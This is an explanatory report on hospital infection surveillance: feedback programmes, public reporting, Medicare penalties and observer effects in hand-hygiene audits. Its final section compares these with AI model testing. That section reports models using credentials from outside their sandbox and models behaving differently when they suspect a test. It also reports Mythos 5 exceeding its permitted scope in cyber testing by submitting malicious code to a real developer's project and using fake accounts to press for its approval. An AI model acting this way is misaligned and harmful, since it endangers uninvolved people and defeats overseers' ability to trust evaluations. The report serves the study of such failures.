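The programme also sent reviewers to check the decisions of 17 units. They agreed with the unit about 167 of 177 patients with positive blood cultures, or 94%, but most of these cases were easy to judge because the patient clearly did not have a central-line infection. The units had reported 17 such infections. The reviewers rejected three of these and added seven that the units had missed, making 21, so by their judgement the units had reported about a fifth too few.

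### What staff did with their infection rates

For *Explaining Matching Michigan*, Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 intensive care units, 17 of which were in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. They grouped the 17 by how much of each unit's practice its staff attributed to the programme. One unit had transformed its care, five had built on improvements already under way, and eleven had changed little.

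In the transformed unit, feedback worked as the programme's designers had hoped. Staff had not thought they had a problem until they saw their infection rate, which was far worse than they had expected. A young consultant (a senior doctor) led the response. Senior nurses watched doctors put in catheters and interrupted if they made a mistake. The consultants insisted that nurses watch them too, so that junior doctors could see the rules applied to everyone. Staff said infections fell to zero.

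Elsewhere the same kind of information often had no effect, or the opposite of the intended one. Some units with high rates decided that the data must be wrong. Others took a low rate as proof that they had nothing to change, although their counts were not always accurate enough to support this. Only three of the 17 units displayed their rates where staff could see them. In some units, managers' only involvement was to demand the monthly figures. A senior nurse in one of these described a return to ticking boxes and a complete lack of interest in how doctors put in catheters.

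Many staff in the eleven low-impact units thought they had solved the problem years earlier. One consultant said wearing a hat was basically the only new requirement. In another unit, someone had crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and written "Exceeding Michigan". Their confidence was partly justified, since chlorhexidine and careful handwashing were routine in every unit the researchers observed, including the two outside the programme. But staff in only eight of the 17 units understood that they should use the checklist while a doctor was putting in the catheter, and staff in only two consistently did so. One junior doctor described wearing gloves but no other protective clothing when putting in catheters, because the consultant did it that way.

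Dixon-Woods and colleagues think agreement among senior doctors and nurses was perhaps the most important influence on how a unit responded. This fits the SHEWHART trial, in which surgeons led the work, and Cochrane's finding that feedback has larger effects when recipients have a local champion. The English programme also had much less contact between units than Keystone. Its teleconferences stopped because few people attended, and units did not meet again after training. Most staff therefore assumed their own practice was typical. Some also distrusted a programme run by a government agency and suspected it would use their data to shame them.

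These observations explain the weak effect of feedback in many units better than they explain why England did worse than Michigan, if it did. No researchers observed the Michigan units in the same way, so Michigan may have had many indifferent units too. The account of why Keystone worked is a theory that Dixon-Woods and others developed afterwards. The English visits were snapshots, and the researchers could not verify the infection rates that units gave them.

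### Later American programmes for hospitals with high rates

The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) paid for a national version of Keystone from 2008, with a target of 1 infection per 1,000 catheter-days. Later programmes focused on hospitals that still had high rates.

CDC funded one of these, STRIVE, which ran from November 2016 to May 2018 and aimed to reduce central-line infections, urinary infections from catheters, *C. difficile* and MRSA bloodstream infections. The review *Implementing strategies to prevent infections in acute-care settings* reports that nearly 400 hospitals took part and that none of the four infections fell significantly. *Quantitative Results of a National Intervention to Prevent Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infection* (Patel, Greene and colleagues, 2019) concludes that the programme did not reduce central-line infections.

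STRIVE had no control group, which usually makes a programme look better than it is. The researchers compared rates before and after the programme in hospitals with an unusually heavy burden of infection, where regression to the mean and the national decline should both have pushed rates down. The lack of a clear fall is therefore more informative than a fall would have been. A modest benefit is still possible. *Quantitative results of a national intervention to prevent hospital-onset methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus* (2019) notes that the programme was short, that MRSA rates were fairly low to begin with and that only a minority of hospitals had made MRSA a priority. The researchers also did not fully assess whether hospitals followed the advice.

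Another AHRQ-funded project applied the same unit-based safety programme as Keystone in intensive care units with high rates of infection from central lines or urinary catheters. Its first two groups included 366 units from 220 hospitals. *Multistate programme to reduce catheter-associated infections in intensive care units* (Meddings, Greene and colleagues, 2020) found no significant reduction in either type of infection. Catheter use did not fall significantly either, which suggests units were not removing unneeded catheters much sooner than before.

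When Michigan's hospitals started in 2003, they could still make some easy improvements, such as stocking chlorhexidine. Hospitals that still had high rates more than a decade later, after a national campaign, probably had problems that were harder to fix. The paper on MRSA in STRIVE concludes that tools and education alone may not be enough for such hospitals.

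## Public reporting and payment penalties in the United States

The programmes in Michigan and England gave infection rates mainly to the staff who could act on them. From the mid-2000s, American states and the federal government added outside pressure by publishing hospitals' figures and cutting payments for infections. Most studies with a comparison group found that these rules made little or no difference. The rules also gave hospitals, which do most of the recording themselves, a reason to record fewer infections.

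### How a hospital's infections reach the public

A hospital's infection-control staff decide which cases fit CDC's definitions and enter them in the National Healthcare Safety Network, CDC's surveillance system. More than 38,000 hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities send it data. CDC uses the data to calculate standardised infection ratios and also sends the data to Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Medicare publishes each hospital's results on its Care Compare website, formerly Hospital Compare.

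To take part in Medicare's quality programmes in 2024, hospitals had to report:

- central-line infections and urinary infections from catheters, in intensive care and on some wards
- surgical infections after colon operations and abdominal hysterectomies
- MRSA bloodstream infections and *C. difficile* infections throughout the hospital

Some hospitals have no published ratio because CDC does not calculate one when its model predicts fewer than one infection. *Can Inpatient Hospital Experiences Predict Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infections?* reports that the site listed 3,617 hospitals in 2011. The model predicted fewer than one infection at 1,120 of them, and another 510 had no intensive care unit. A patient could look up a central-line ratio for only 55% of these hospitals.

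Many states had passed disclosure laws before Medicare's requirement. By January 2013, 37 states and territories required hospitals to submit infection data, according to *State-Mandated Reporting of Health Care-Associated Infections in the United States* (Herzig, Reagan and colleagues, 2014). Most of the laws took effect in 2006 and 2007. Of the states with laws, 92% required reports of central-line infections in adult intensive care, but only about half required reports of MRSA or *C. difficile*. Only some states published the results with each hospital's name.

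### Medicare's refusal to pay for infections

Medicare pays hospitals a largely fixed amount for each admission, based on the patient's diagnoses and treatment. A complication that began in hospital could raise that amount, so a hospital could receive more money for a patient it had infected. In October 2008 Medicare stopped paying extra for certain complications it considered preventable, including central-line infections and urinary infections from catheters.

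Lee, Kleinman and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals*, studied 398 hospitals or hospital systems from January 2006 to March 2011. The policy applied nationally, so they had no exempt hospitals for comparison and used an exempt infection instead, pneumonia in patients on ventilators. If the policy worked, the two targeted infections should have started to fall faster after October 2008, while the trend in pneumonia should have stayed the same.

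| Infection | Did the policy apply? | Rate after the policy relative to before, adjusted for earlier trends |
|---|---|---|
| Central-line infection | Yes | 1.00 (p = 0.97) |
| Urinary infection from a catheter | Yes | 1.03 (p = 0.08) |
| Ventilator pneumonia | No | 0.99 (p = 0.52) |

All three infections had been declining long before the policy, and afterwards the targeted ones fell no faster than pneumonia. Vaz, Kleinman and colleagues (2015) followed central-line infections until the end of 2013 and again found no change in the trend, whether or not hospitals served many poor patients.

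The hospitals in Lee's study were already sending infection data to CDC before October 2008, so the result shows that non-payment added nothing measurable to existing surveillance. The new charts in the Early 2RIS trial also added nothing measurable to existing surveillance. Hospitals that had never counted their infections might have responded differently to non-payment.

### State disclosure laws

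Studies of the state laws disagree. *Impact of State Reporting Laws on Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infection Rates* (Liu, Herzig and colleagues, 2016) covered 475 adult intensive care units in 244 hospitals from 2006 to 2012. After adjustment for the overall trend, central-line infection rates were 34% lower in states with reporting laws (rate ratio 0.66), and the difference lasted for more than six years.

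The difference appeared about six months before the laws took effect. Hospitals may have improved care to prepare for publication, and Liu and colleagues think the likely causes are changes in the use of central lines or more resources for infection control. But rates may also have been falling for other reasons in the states that passed laws. If a state's legislature takes an interest in infections, its hospitals, insurers and patient groups probably do too.

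Pakyz and Edmond (2015), in *Influence of State Laws Mandating Reporting of Healthcare-Associated Infections*, found no effect. They compared the central-line ratios of 159 academic hospitals, which they divided into three groups:

- 92 in states that required hospitals to submit data and published the results with hospitals' names
- 33 in states whose reporting laws did not meet all of these conditions
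- 34 in states with no such law

The ratios did not differ significantly between the groups, but the study compared them at a single time, which can miss an improvement. If a law cut one state's ratio from 1.2 to 0.8, and a state without a law had a ratio of 0.8 all along, a researcher who compared them afterwards would see no difference. Pakyz and Edmond took their ratios from Medicare's website, so hospitals in states without laws were already disclosing their results nationally. Their study therefore mainly tests whether a state law adds anything to federal disclosure.

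Zachariah, Reagan and colleagues (2014) found in *The Association of State Legal Mandates for Data Submission* that neonatal units in states with a reporting law were more likely to follow recommended practices for central lines at least 95% of the time. This association weakened the longer a law had been in force. Units in these states were no more likely than those in other states to have fewer infections than predicted.

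Liu's study is better suited to measuring change because it followed units over several years. But its estimate is large for a rule that only requires disclosure. It also relies on infections that hospitals counted themselves, so a law might have made hospitals safer or made them stricter about what they recorded.

### The penalty for the worst-scoring quarter

In October 2014 Medicare began to penalise hospitals directly through the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program. The program gives each hospital a score that combines infections with other complications, and cuts Medicare payments by 1% for the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals. The penalties total more than $300 million a year.

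Sankaran, Sukul and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in hospital safety following penalties in the US Hospital Acquired Condition*, used regression discontinuity to examine the first year's penalties. Hospitals just on either side of the penalty cut-off are probably much alike, so a later difference between them is likely to come from the penalty. The data covered 3,238 hospitals and about 15.5 million stays.

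The penalty was associated with 0.16 fewer complications per 1,000 stays (95% confidence interval, 0.53 fewer to 0.20 more). Penalised hospitals averaged 2.72 complications per 1,000 stays, so the best estimate is a reduction of about 6%, but the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a fifth to a small increase. The changes in complications, readmissions and deaths were not statistically significant.

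Hospitals on both sides of the cut-off knew that they could lose money the next year. Sankaran's study therefore measures the effect of receiving a penalty and cannot detect an improvement that the threat of one produced everywhere. Gai (2025), in *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures*, examined the effect of the threat by comparing operations for which the programme counts surgical infections (colon surgery and abdominal hysterectomy) with operations for which it does not, such as keyhole gallbladder surgery and pacemaker fitting.

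Gai used national Medicare records from January 2012 to September 2015 to compare about 80,000 colon operations and 12,000 hysterectomies with four groups of other operations. Depending on the comparison group, the relative change in infections after colon surgery ranged from 2.9 fewer to 4.2 more per 1,000 patients. For hysterectomy, it ranged from 1.3 fewer to 3.1 more. None of these differences was statistically significant, so Gai found no sign that infections fell faster after the operations the programme counted.

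These results are not precise enough to rule out a modest benefit. Gai identified infections from diagnosis codes, which are unreliable, and could not link a patient's readmission to the original operation. With one alternative set of codes, which captured far fewer infections, the infection rate after colon surgery did improve, by 5 to 8 per 1,000 patients. If surgeons took more care in other operations as well as in colon surgery, the comparison would hide the benefit.

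Other evaluations also disagree. Gai describes a 2019 study of Michigan hospitals that found no improvement, and a 2024 study of 2,896 hospitals that found significant reductions between 2013 and 2020. The 2024 study had little data from before the programme, so it is hard to tell whether penalised hospitals were already improving faster than others.

### Why the penalty may have had little effect

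Medicare penalises the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals, however much the whole group improves. A hospital can cut its infections and still lose money if others cut theirs faster. The penalty is also a flat 1% of Medicare payments, so a hospital with $100 million in payments loses $1 million whether it is barely inside the worst quarter or has the worst score in the country. A very poor performer therefore saves no money by improving moderately.

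Hospitals also learn little from the score about what to fix. Kyle Sheetz, who led the Michigan study, notes in *Federal program that punishes hospitals may not improve patient outcomes* (U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation) that the steps that prevent falls may be unrelated to those that prevent central-line infections. A hospital needs a separate plan for each. Cochrane's reviewers found that feedback worked better when it came with specific advice, and the 1% payment cut includes no such advice.

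A penalty also does not always mean worse care. *Measurement matters* (Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues, 2021) used records from 14 states to study how Medicare's frequent changes to the scoring affected penalties. According to Gai's summary, recalibration of the complication measures drove penalties more than changes in hospitals' performance did. *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (Serpa, Gemeinhardt and colleagues, 2024) found that major teaching hospitals that serve many poor patients were twice as likely to be penalized as non-teaching hospitals that do not. These teaching hospitals may give worse care, but they may also treat sicker patients than the score accounts for.

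AHRQ PSNet (2019), a federal patient-safety website, contrasts the penalties with voluntary improvement programmes, which it credits with marked reductions in complications. The contrast is less clear for hospitals with high infection rates, where two voluntary programmes, STRIVE and the later AHRQ-funded project, also did not significantly reduce infections.

### When hospitals count their own infections

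Central-line infections are harder to identify than one would think from the published ratios. A positive blood test from a patient with a central line usually counts, but not if the microbes came from an infection elsewhere in the body, such as the lungs or a wound. Someone at the hospital has to decide where the microbes came from, often using incomplete records.

In *Quality of traditional surveillance for public reporting of nosocomial bloodstream infection rates* (2010), Lin, Hota and colleagues tested how consistently hospitals made this decision. They compared infection-control staff's counts from 20 intensive care units at four medical centres between 2004 and 2007 with those of a computer algorithm that applied an adapted version of CDC's definition to the same patients' records. The staff did not know about the study.

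The median rate was 3.3 infections per 1,000 catheter-days according to staff and 9.0 according to the algorithm. The two sets of rates had a correlation of only 0.34, where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking and 0 means none. The correlation was 0.83 at one centre and 0.10 at another. Of the four centres, the one with the lowest rate according to staff (2.4) had the highest according to the algorithm (12.6), so a patient who chose it for its low published rate might have chosen the centre with the highest infection rate.

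The algorithm may have counted too many infections, because it could not weigh clinical evidence as a person can. But if it had overcounted by a similar proportion at every centre, their ranking would have stayed the same. Lin and colleagues concluded that the centres applied CDC's definition differently. Their study does not show that anyone cheated, since most state reporting laws took effect during or after the period it covers, and careful people can reach different decisions about the same patient. Publishing the rates, or attaching money to them, gives hospitals an incentive to decide doubtful cases in their own favour.

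### Fewer blood cultures and disputed cases

A doctor can also keep an infection out of the count by not ordering a blood culture. Flett, Ozonoff and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Mandatory Public Reporting of Central Line–Associated Bloodstream Infections*, looked for this in intensive care units at 17 children's hospitals before and after state reporting laws took effect. The rate of blood cultures did not change significantly (ratio 1.03 for children's units and 1.06 for neonatal units), and neither did antibiotic use. The confidence interval for children's units ran from 0.82 to 1.28, so the study could have missed a reduction of up to 18%.

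Germany's surveillance network is confidential, so hospitals there face less public exposure than in the United States. *Nudge to better care* compares German intensive care units in 2006 and 2015. In the 90 units with data for both years, the median central-line infection rate fell from 0.8 to 0.2 per 1,000 catheter-days. Less testing cannot explain the decline, because blood cultures in these units more than doubled, from 58 to 128 per 1,000 patient-days.

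Some American hospitals do work on the count as well as the infections. Musgrove, Ruby and colleagues (2024), in *Using interprofessional collaboration to reduce reported rates of central-line–associated bloodstream infection*, describe a programme in a surgical intensive care unit at Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit. The team did four things:

- reduced unnecessary blood cultures
- looked for other sources of bloodstream infections
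- improved documentation
- removed central lines promptly

Removing lines prevents infections. The other three steps can lower the reported rate even if just as many patients get ill, although they may also improve care. An unnecessary culture can pick up skin bacteria and lead to pointless antibiotics, and a patient with an undiscovered abscess benefits when someone looks for it. The reported rate alone cannot show how much of the fall came from prevention.

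If hospitals were moving cases out of the central-line category on a large scale, bloodstream infections attributed to other sources should rise as central-line infections fall. In Pennsylvania, where hospitals must report both, there was no such rise over a two-year period. Lee's results on non-payment are also reassuring, because undercounting would have made the policy look effective, yet recorded infections followed the same trend as before. The fall in recorded infections that Liu estimates for the state laws could reflect either prevention or undercounting.

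### External validation and simpler definitions

One remedy is for outsiders to check the hospital's count. The CDC distinguishes two levels of checking by state health departments. At the first, officials look for missing or implausible data and contact the hospital. At the second, they audit medical or laboratory records for infections the hospital should have reported. Only an audit can find a case that was never reported. States differ widely in how much they check, and some check only one facility.

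Uneven auditing can put hospitals with accurate infection counts at a disadvantage. Medicare ranks hospitals whose counts include missed infections found by an audit against hospitals whose records nobody has checked. Auditing would be fairer if every state did it to the same standard.

Another remedy is a definition that leaves less to judgement. CDC already counts hospital-onset MRSA bloodstream infections from laboratory results and the date of the sample, so no clinician has to judge the source. A broader measure, hospital-onset bacteraemia, does the same for bloodstream infections with other microbes. A hospital can't remove a case by arguing that the infection started in the lungs. But the broader measure includes more infections that staff could not have prevented, and it still depends on doctors ordering blood cultures.

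Computers can apply such definitions to every patient. In *Computer Algorithms To Detect Bloodstream Infections*, Trick, Zagorski and colleagues (2004) considered automated surveillance an accurate alternative to manual counting. *First results of a national deployment of a fully automated central-line-associated bloodstream* reports on a Swiss system that analysed 7,832 positive blood cultures from intensive care in six hospital networks in 2022 and 2023. The system counts central-line infections and, separately, all bloodstream infections that begin in intensive care.

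In a sample that reviewers checked by hand, the Swiss algorithm found 86.5% of the central-line infections, and 87.0% of the cases it flagged were correct. If there were 100 true infections, it would flag about 99 cases, of which 86 or 87 would be real. The total would be almost right because missed cases and false alarms nearly cancel out. An algorithm like this can make mistakes, but it applies the same rules in every hospital, regardless of how the results affect the hospital's budget.

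### Infections during and after the pandemic

Before the pandemic, American hospitals had made substantial progress against central-line infections. The national ratio fell by 31% between 2015 and 2019, according to Patel, Weiner-Lastinger and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on central-line–associated bloodstream infections*. The review *Prevention of Catheter-Related Infections and Complications* reports that rates then rose by 24% between 2019 and 2020, and by 50% in intensive care. If the 2015 level is 1, the overall figures imply

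1 × 0.69 × 1.24 ≈ 0.86,

so hospitals lost more than half of four years' progress in a single year.

Infections have since fallen again. The table shows the changes for 2023, from the American Organization for Nursing Leadership's summary *CDC report*, and for 2024, from CDC's latest progress report.

| Acute-care hospitals | 2022 to 2023 | 2023 to 2024 | Both years combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central-line infections | −15% | −9% | −23% |
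| Urinary infections from catheters | −11% | −10% | −20% |
| Hospital-onset MRSA bloodstream infections | −16% | −7% | −22% |
| Hospital-onset *C. difficile* infections | −13% | −11% | −23% |
| Ventilator-associated events | −5% | −2% | −7% |

*Device and surgical procedure-related infections in Canadian acute care hospitals, 2019–2023* cites American figures for comparison, which show that central-line infections in intensive care were 23% below the 2015 baseline in 2023. A further 10% fall in 2024 put them about 31% below it. This matches the national reduction by 2019, although the 2019 figure also covers ordinary wards.

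Progress differs greatly by type of infection. In 2024, 46 states and territories had significantly fewer central-line infections than the 2015 model predicts, and one had more. For ventilator-associated events, which Medicare does not require acute-care hospitals to report, 11 had fewer than predicted and 24 had more. Surgical infections after hysterectomy rose by 8% in 2024, even though Medicare publishes them and penalises hospitals for them. Only three states had fewer than predicted, and six had more. The contrast between central-line infections and ventilator-associated events is therefore weaker evidence for mandatory reporting than it looks.

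Hospitals that kept reporting infections during the pandemic still lost their earlier gains quickly in 2020. Preventing a central-line infection requires a nurse with time to watch a doctor insert the catheter and a team with time to ask each day whether it can come out. Staff in hospitals full of COVID-19 patients had less time for both. The recovery suggests that hospitals had kept the knowledge and equipment, and could return to their earlier practice when conditions improved.

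The year 2020 is poor evidence of what happens without feedback, because Medicare suspended its reporting requirement in the second quarter just as patients became much sicker, staff ran short and many units had to change how they worked. CDC's prediction model, based on 2015 data, did not allow for such patients. Reporting resumed as the pandemic eased, so the cause of the later fall in infections is no easier to identify. A clean test would withhold infection reports from some hospitals at random while patients and staffing stayed similar in both groups.

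## Behaviour under observation in hand-hygiene audits and AI model tests

Hand-hygiene audits can mislead even when everyone records honestly, because staff clean their hands more often when they notice an auditor. Researchers call this change in behaviour an observer effect, or the Hawthorne effect. AI developers have a similar problem when a model behaves differently because its input looks like a test.

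### Hand cleaning within sight of an auditor

Hospitals had long assumed that audits inflate compliance, but had little data on how much. Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, measured the effect over eight months on two organ transplant wards in a Canadian hospital. An electronic location system recorded when workers cleaned their hands, whether or not an auditor was there. In hallways within sight of an auditor, staff cleaned their hands about three times as often as when no auditor was visible. The increase came after the auditors arrived, so the auditors are unlikely to have simply chosen busy times.

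*Quantifying the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance* (2015), by Hagel and colleagues, describes a similar comparison in a 24-bed intensive care unit in Jena, Germany. Electronic dispensers recorded 21 hand cleanings an hour when staff were observed and 8 when they were not.

These systems count hand cleanings but not missed opportunities, so three times as many cleanings does not mean three times the compliance. For cleanings to triple on the Canadian wards, either ordinary compliance was a third or less, or there were more opportunities near the auditors, or staff also cleaned their hands when they didn't need to. It is hard to tell which from dispenser data. In *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, a study of Wi-Fi dispensers in intensive care, researchers had to base the expected number of cleanings on a standard patient, although real patients' needs varied widely.

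### Covert and open audits in the same hospital

Covert observers can count both hand cleanings and the opportunities for them, which is one reason the Feedback Intervention Trial used them. In *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018) compared covert and open audits at a 1,408-bed teaching hospital in Taiwan over 15 months. The 38 open observers were mostly nurses. The 93 covert observers were mostly medical students, who watched staff during their normal duties, memorised a short code for each opportunity and wrote it down soon afterwards. Wu and colleagues matched 3,047 pairs of observations by department, occupation, location and time of day.

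| | Open audit | Covert audit | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 78% | 55% | 24 |
| Nurses | 84% | 54% | 30 |
| Doctors | 68% | 57% | 11 |
| Intensive care | 81% | 69% | 11 |
| Ordinary wards | 78% | 50% | 28 |
| Outpatient clinics | 65% | 24% | 41 |

Nurses scored 16 points higher than doctors in the open audit, but the two groups scored about the same in the covert audit. A manager who saw only the open scores would have concentrated help on doctors and missed how often nurses skipped hand cleaning when nobody seemed to be watching.

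Differences between the observers may explain part of the gap. Nurses might have judged their colleagues leniently, or students might have overlooked some hand cleaning while following a ward round. Both groups had nearly identical training and passed the same tests, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, a study in a São Paulo intensive care unit, avoids the problem by using sensors both with and without human observers present. In the study's second phase, human observers recorded 65% compliance in two rooms, while sensors recorded 71% over the same period. With no human observer present, the sensors recorded 40% across more than 26,000 opportunities. Lenient observers cannot explain the 31-point gap between the two sensor figures. However, the lower figure comes from an enhanced version of the system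 that ran day and night, so it includes hours when staff may have behaved differently for other reasons.

The effect of observation depends on whether staff notice the auditor, so a hospital can't correct its scores by subtracting a fixed 24 points. In interviews for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, an infection-control worker described a nurse going into a room to warn colleagues: "Oh, they're out there observing. Wash your hands." Another hospital used students, whom staff did not recognise for about the first month. As staff get better at spotting auditors, a ward's score can rise without any change in its ordinary practice.

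Staff recognising auditors can also bias a randomised trial. If auditors regularly visit the wards that receive feedback, staff there will recognise them sooner than staff on the control wards. Random assignment does not prevent this, but covert measurement does if the observers remain unnoticed. For *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, researchers gave observers a cover story and limited each visit to 15 minutes, because earlier work had found that compliance tends to rise after about that long.

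Despite these problems, direct observation remains the "gold standard", according to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, partly because an observer can check all five moments for hand hygiene. Wu and colleagues suggest keeping open audits mainly to give staff feedback, and not using the scores to compare occupations, wards or hospitals.

### Observation as an intervention

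An auditor's presence can prompt staff to clean their hands, which is useful in itself. Haessler (2014) therefore calls this effect "a definite problem, but also an opportunity" in *The Hawthorne effect in measurements of hand hygiene compliance*. Wu and colleagues mention frequent observation as a way to raise compliance, which should work best where the observer effect is largest.

The difficulty is coverage. Human auditors see fewer than 1% of hand-hygiene opportunities, according to *Group Electronic Monitoring of Hand Hygiene on Inpatient Units* (2020). Suppose that auditors watch 1% of opportunities, that compliance is 78% when they are present and 55% when they are not, and that the effect ends when they leave. Overall compliance is then

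0.01 × 78% + 0.99 × 55% ≈ 55.2%,

a gain of only 0.2 points. The audit would report 78%.

Occasional audits would be more useful if their effect on hand cleaning lasted after the auditors left. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020) looked for a lasting effect on two transplant wards, using an electronic system that kept recording hand cleaning after the audits. They found that the effect lasted only a limited time.

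Electronic monitoring can cover almost every hand-hygiene opportunity. The 2020 group-monitoring study was a stepped-wedge trial on 26 medical and surgical units, with 746 beds, in five Ontario hospitals. The system measured compliance for each unit rather than each individual. Staff received the result every day and chose their own improvements. IFPOC's *Multicenter Improvement Study Using Electronic Hand Hygiene Monitoring*, a summary of the project, concludes that accurate measurement must be combined with improvement led by the units. The trial also tracked the spread of infection, but the summary's highlights include only better measurement and compliance, not fewer infections. Most earlier feedback trials had the same pattern.

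The trial tested monitoring together with daily feedback and local improvement work, so it cannot isolate the effect of constant observation. The São Paulo figures suggest that this effect is small, since compliance was only 40% in rooms where sensors ran all day, and sensors do not seem to affect staff the way an observing colleague does.

When electronic monitoring raises compliance, the gain may not last. *Electronic monitoring increases hand hygiene compliance*, from Becker's ASC, describes a study that followed 71 hospital units with radio-frequency identification systems for three and a half years. Compliance rose at first, then gradually declined. Units that already had high compliance improved more than others, whereas Cochrane's reviewers found that feedback usually helps most where performance is poor. Perhaps monitoring works best on wards that already have the staff and habits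 to respond to it.

### The same test on successive AI models

AI developers run many of the same tests on each new model and publish the results in a document called a system card. The results form a series, much like a ward's quarterly audit scores. In one such test, the company Anthropic weakens the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine a model while it works, and records whether the model uses credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

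The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, contains a very large improvement on this test. Help Net Security (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports these figures:

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

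The rate for Mythos 5.2 is 92% lower than for Mythos 5. Few hospital programmes have achieved a comparable reduction. A laboratory test also avoids some of the hospitals' difficulties, because the developer sets the conditions, knows how many opportunities each model had and doesn't have to wait for a patient to fall ill. The reduction is good evidence that the newer models do this much less often in the test. The difference between the last two models is too small to interpret, since in 1,000 scenarios it would be two cases.

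The figures do not measure how often any of the models would do the same in ordinary use. To estimate that, Anthropic would need to know whether a model behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tested a version of the model before release. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

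How much this matters depends on what the model does with the suspicion. Let *s* be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, *p* its failure rate in those scenarios and *q* its failure rate in the rest. Then

failure rate in the test = *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *q*.

Suppose an older and a newer model both behave perfectly when they suspect a test and fail 49% of the time when they do not. If the older model suspects a test in 20% of scenarios and the newer one in 94%, their measured failure rates would be 0.80 × 49% ≈ 39% and 0.06 × 49% ≈ 3%, respectively. These rates would resemble Anthropic's, although the newer model would be no safer in ordinary use.

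Anthropic's own measurements make such an extreme case less likely. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses them in detail. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews transcripts from a broad behavioural audit. A judge then scores how strongly the evidence connects awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more out of 10 was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

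Suppose that awareness in the sandbox test had risen from 32% to 43%, and that it prevented every failure. The share of scenarios without it would have fallen from 68% to 57%. If nothing else had changed, a failure rate of 39% would have dropped to

39% × 57 ÷ 68 ≈ 33%.

On these figures, growing awareness explains only a small part of the fall to 3.1%. But the audit used different scenarios from the sandbox test, and the 32% is for Opus 5, not Mythos 5. The 43% and AISI's 96% also differ in what they measure, because AISI's figure includes cases where the model merely considered the possibility that it was being tested, whereas Anthropic's score requires a link to a choice. Neither figure measures awareness in the sandbox test.

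cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic provides little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. Readers of the system card can't tell whether it makes the test results look better or worse, or by how much.

### A test that reached real people

A model can also behave worse because it suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on attacking simulated computer networks, with internet access deliberately left on. In 9 of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to an uninvolved developer's software project and used fake accounts to press for approval. The developer never accepted the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

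In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for that conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models had similar but less prominent problems.

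A nurse who sees an auditor has a reason to follow the hand-hygiene rules, whereas a model that suspects a test may follow its rules more carefully because someone is watching, or break them because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. A failure rate from a test can therefore be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary use. Mythos 5 might have avoided some of the behaviour counted in its 39% in the sandbox test if it had believed the setting was real. However, it acted against real people in July, so Anthropic cannot dismiss such failures as harmless play-acting. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

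Newer models did much better when Anthropic and AISI examined the same kind of behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the evaluation. Either explanation could also account for the sandbox figures.

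### The search for failures outside the test scores

One way to choose between the explanations would be to measure the same failure in ordinary use. Researchers have data from ordinary use for some chatbot failures, but Anthropic did not publish a comparable series for the sandbox behaviour with its figures.

Anthropic has, however, searched its own records for cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no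 others of similar or worse severity.

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases nobody had noticed, which is closer to hospital surveillance than to incident reporting. But dividing the four incidents found by that total does not give a useful failure rate, because many of the transcripts came from tests and training, and a model without internet access could not have reached a real system.

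### Anthropic's risk rating and METR's review

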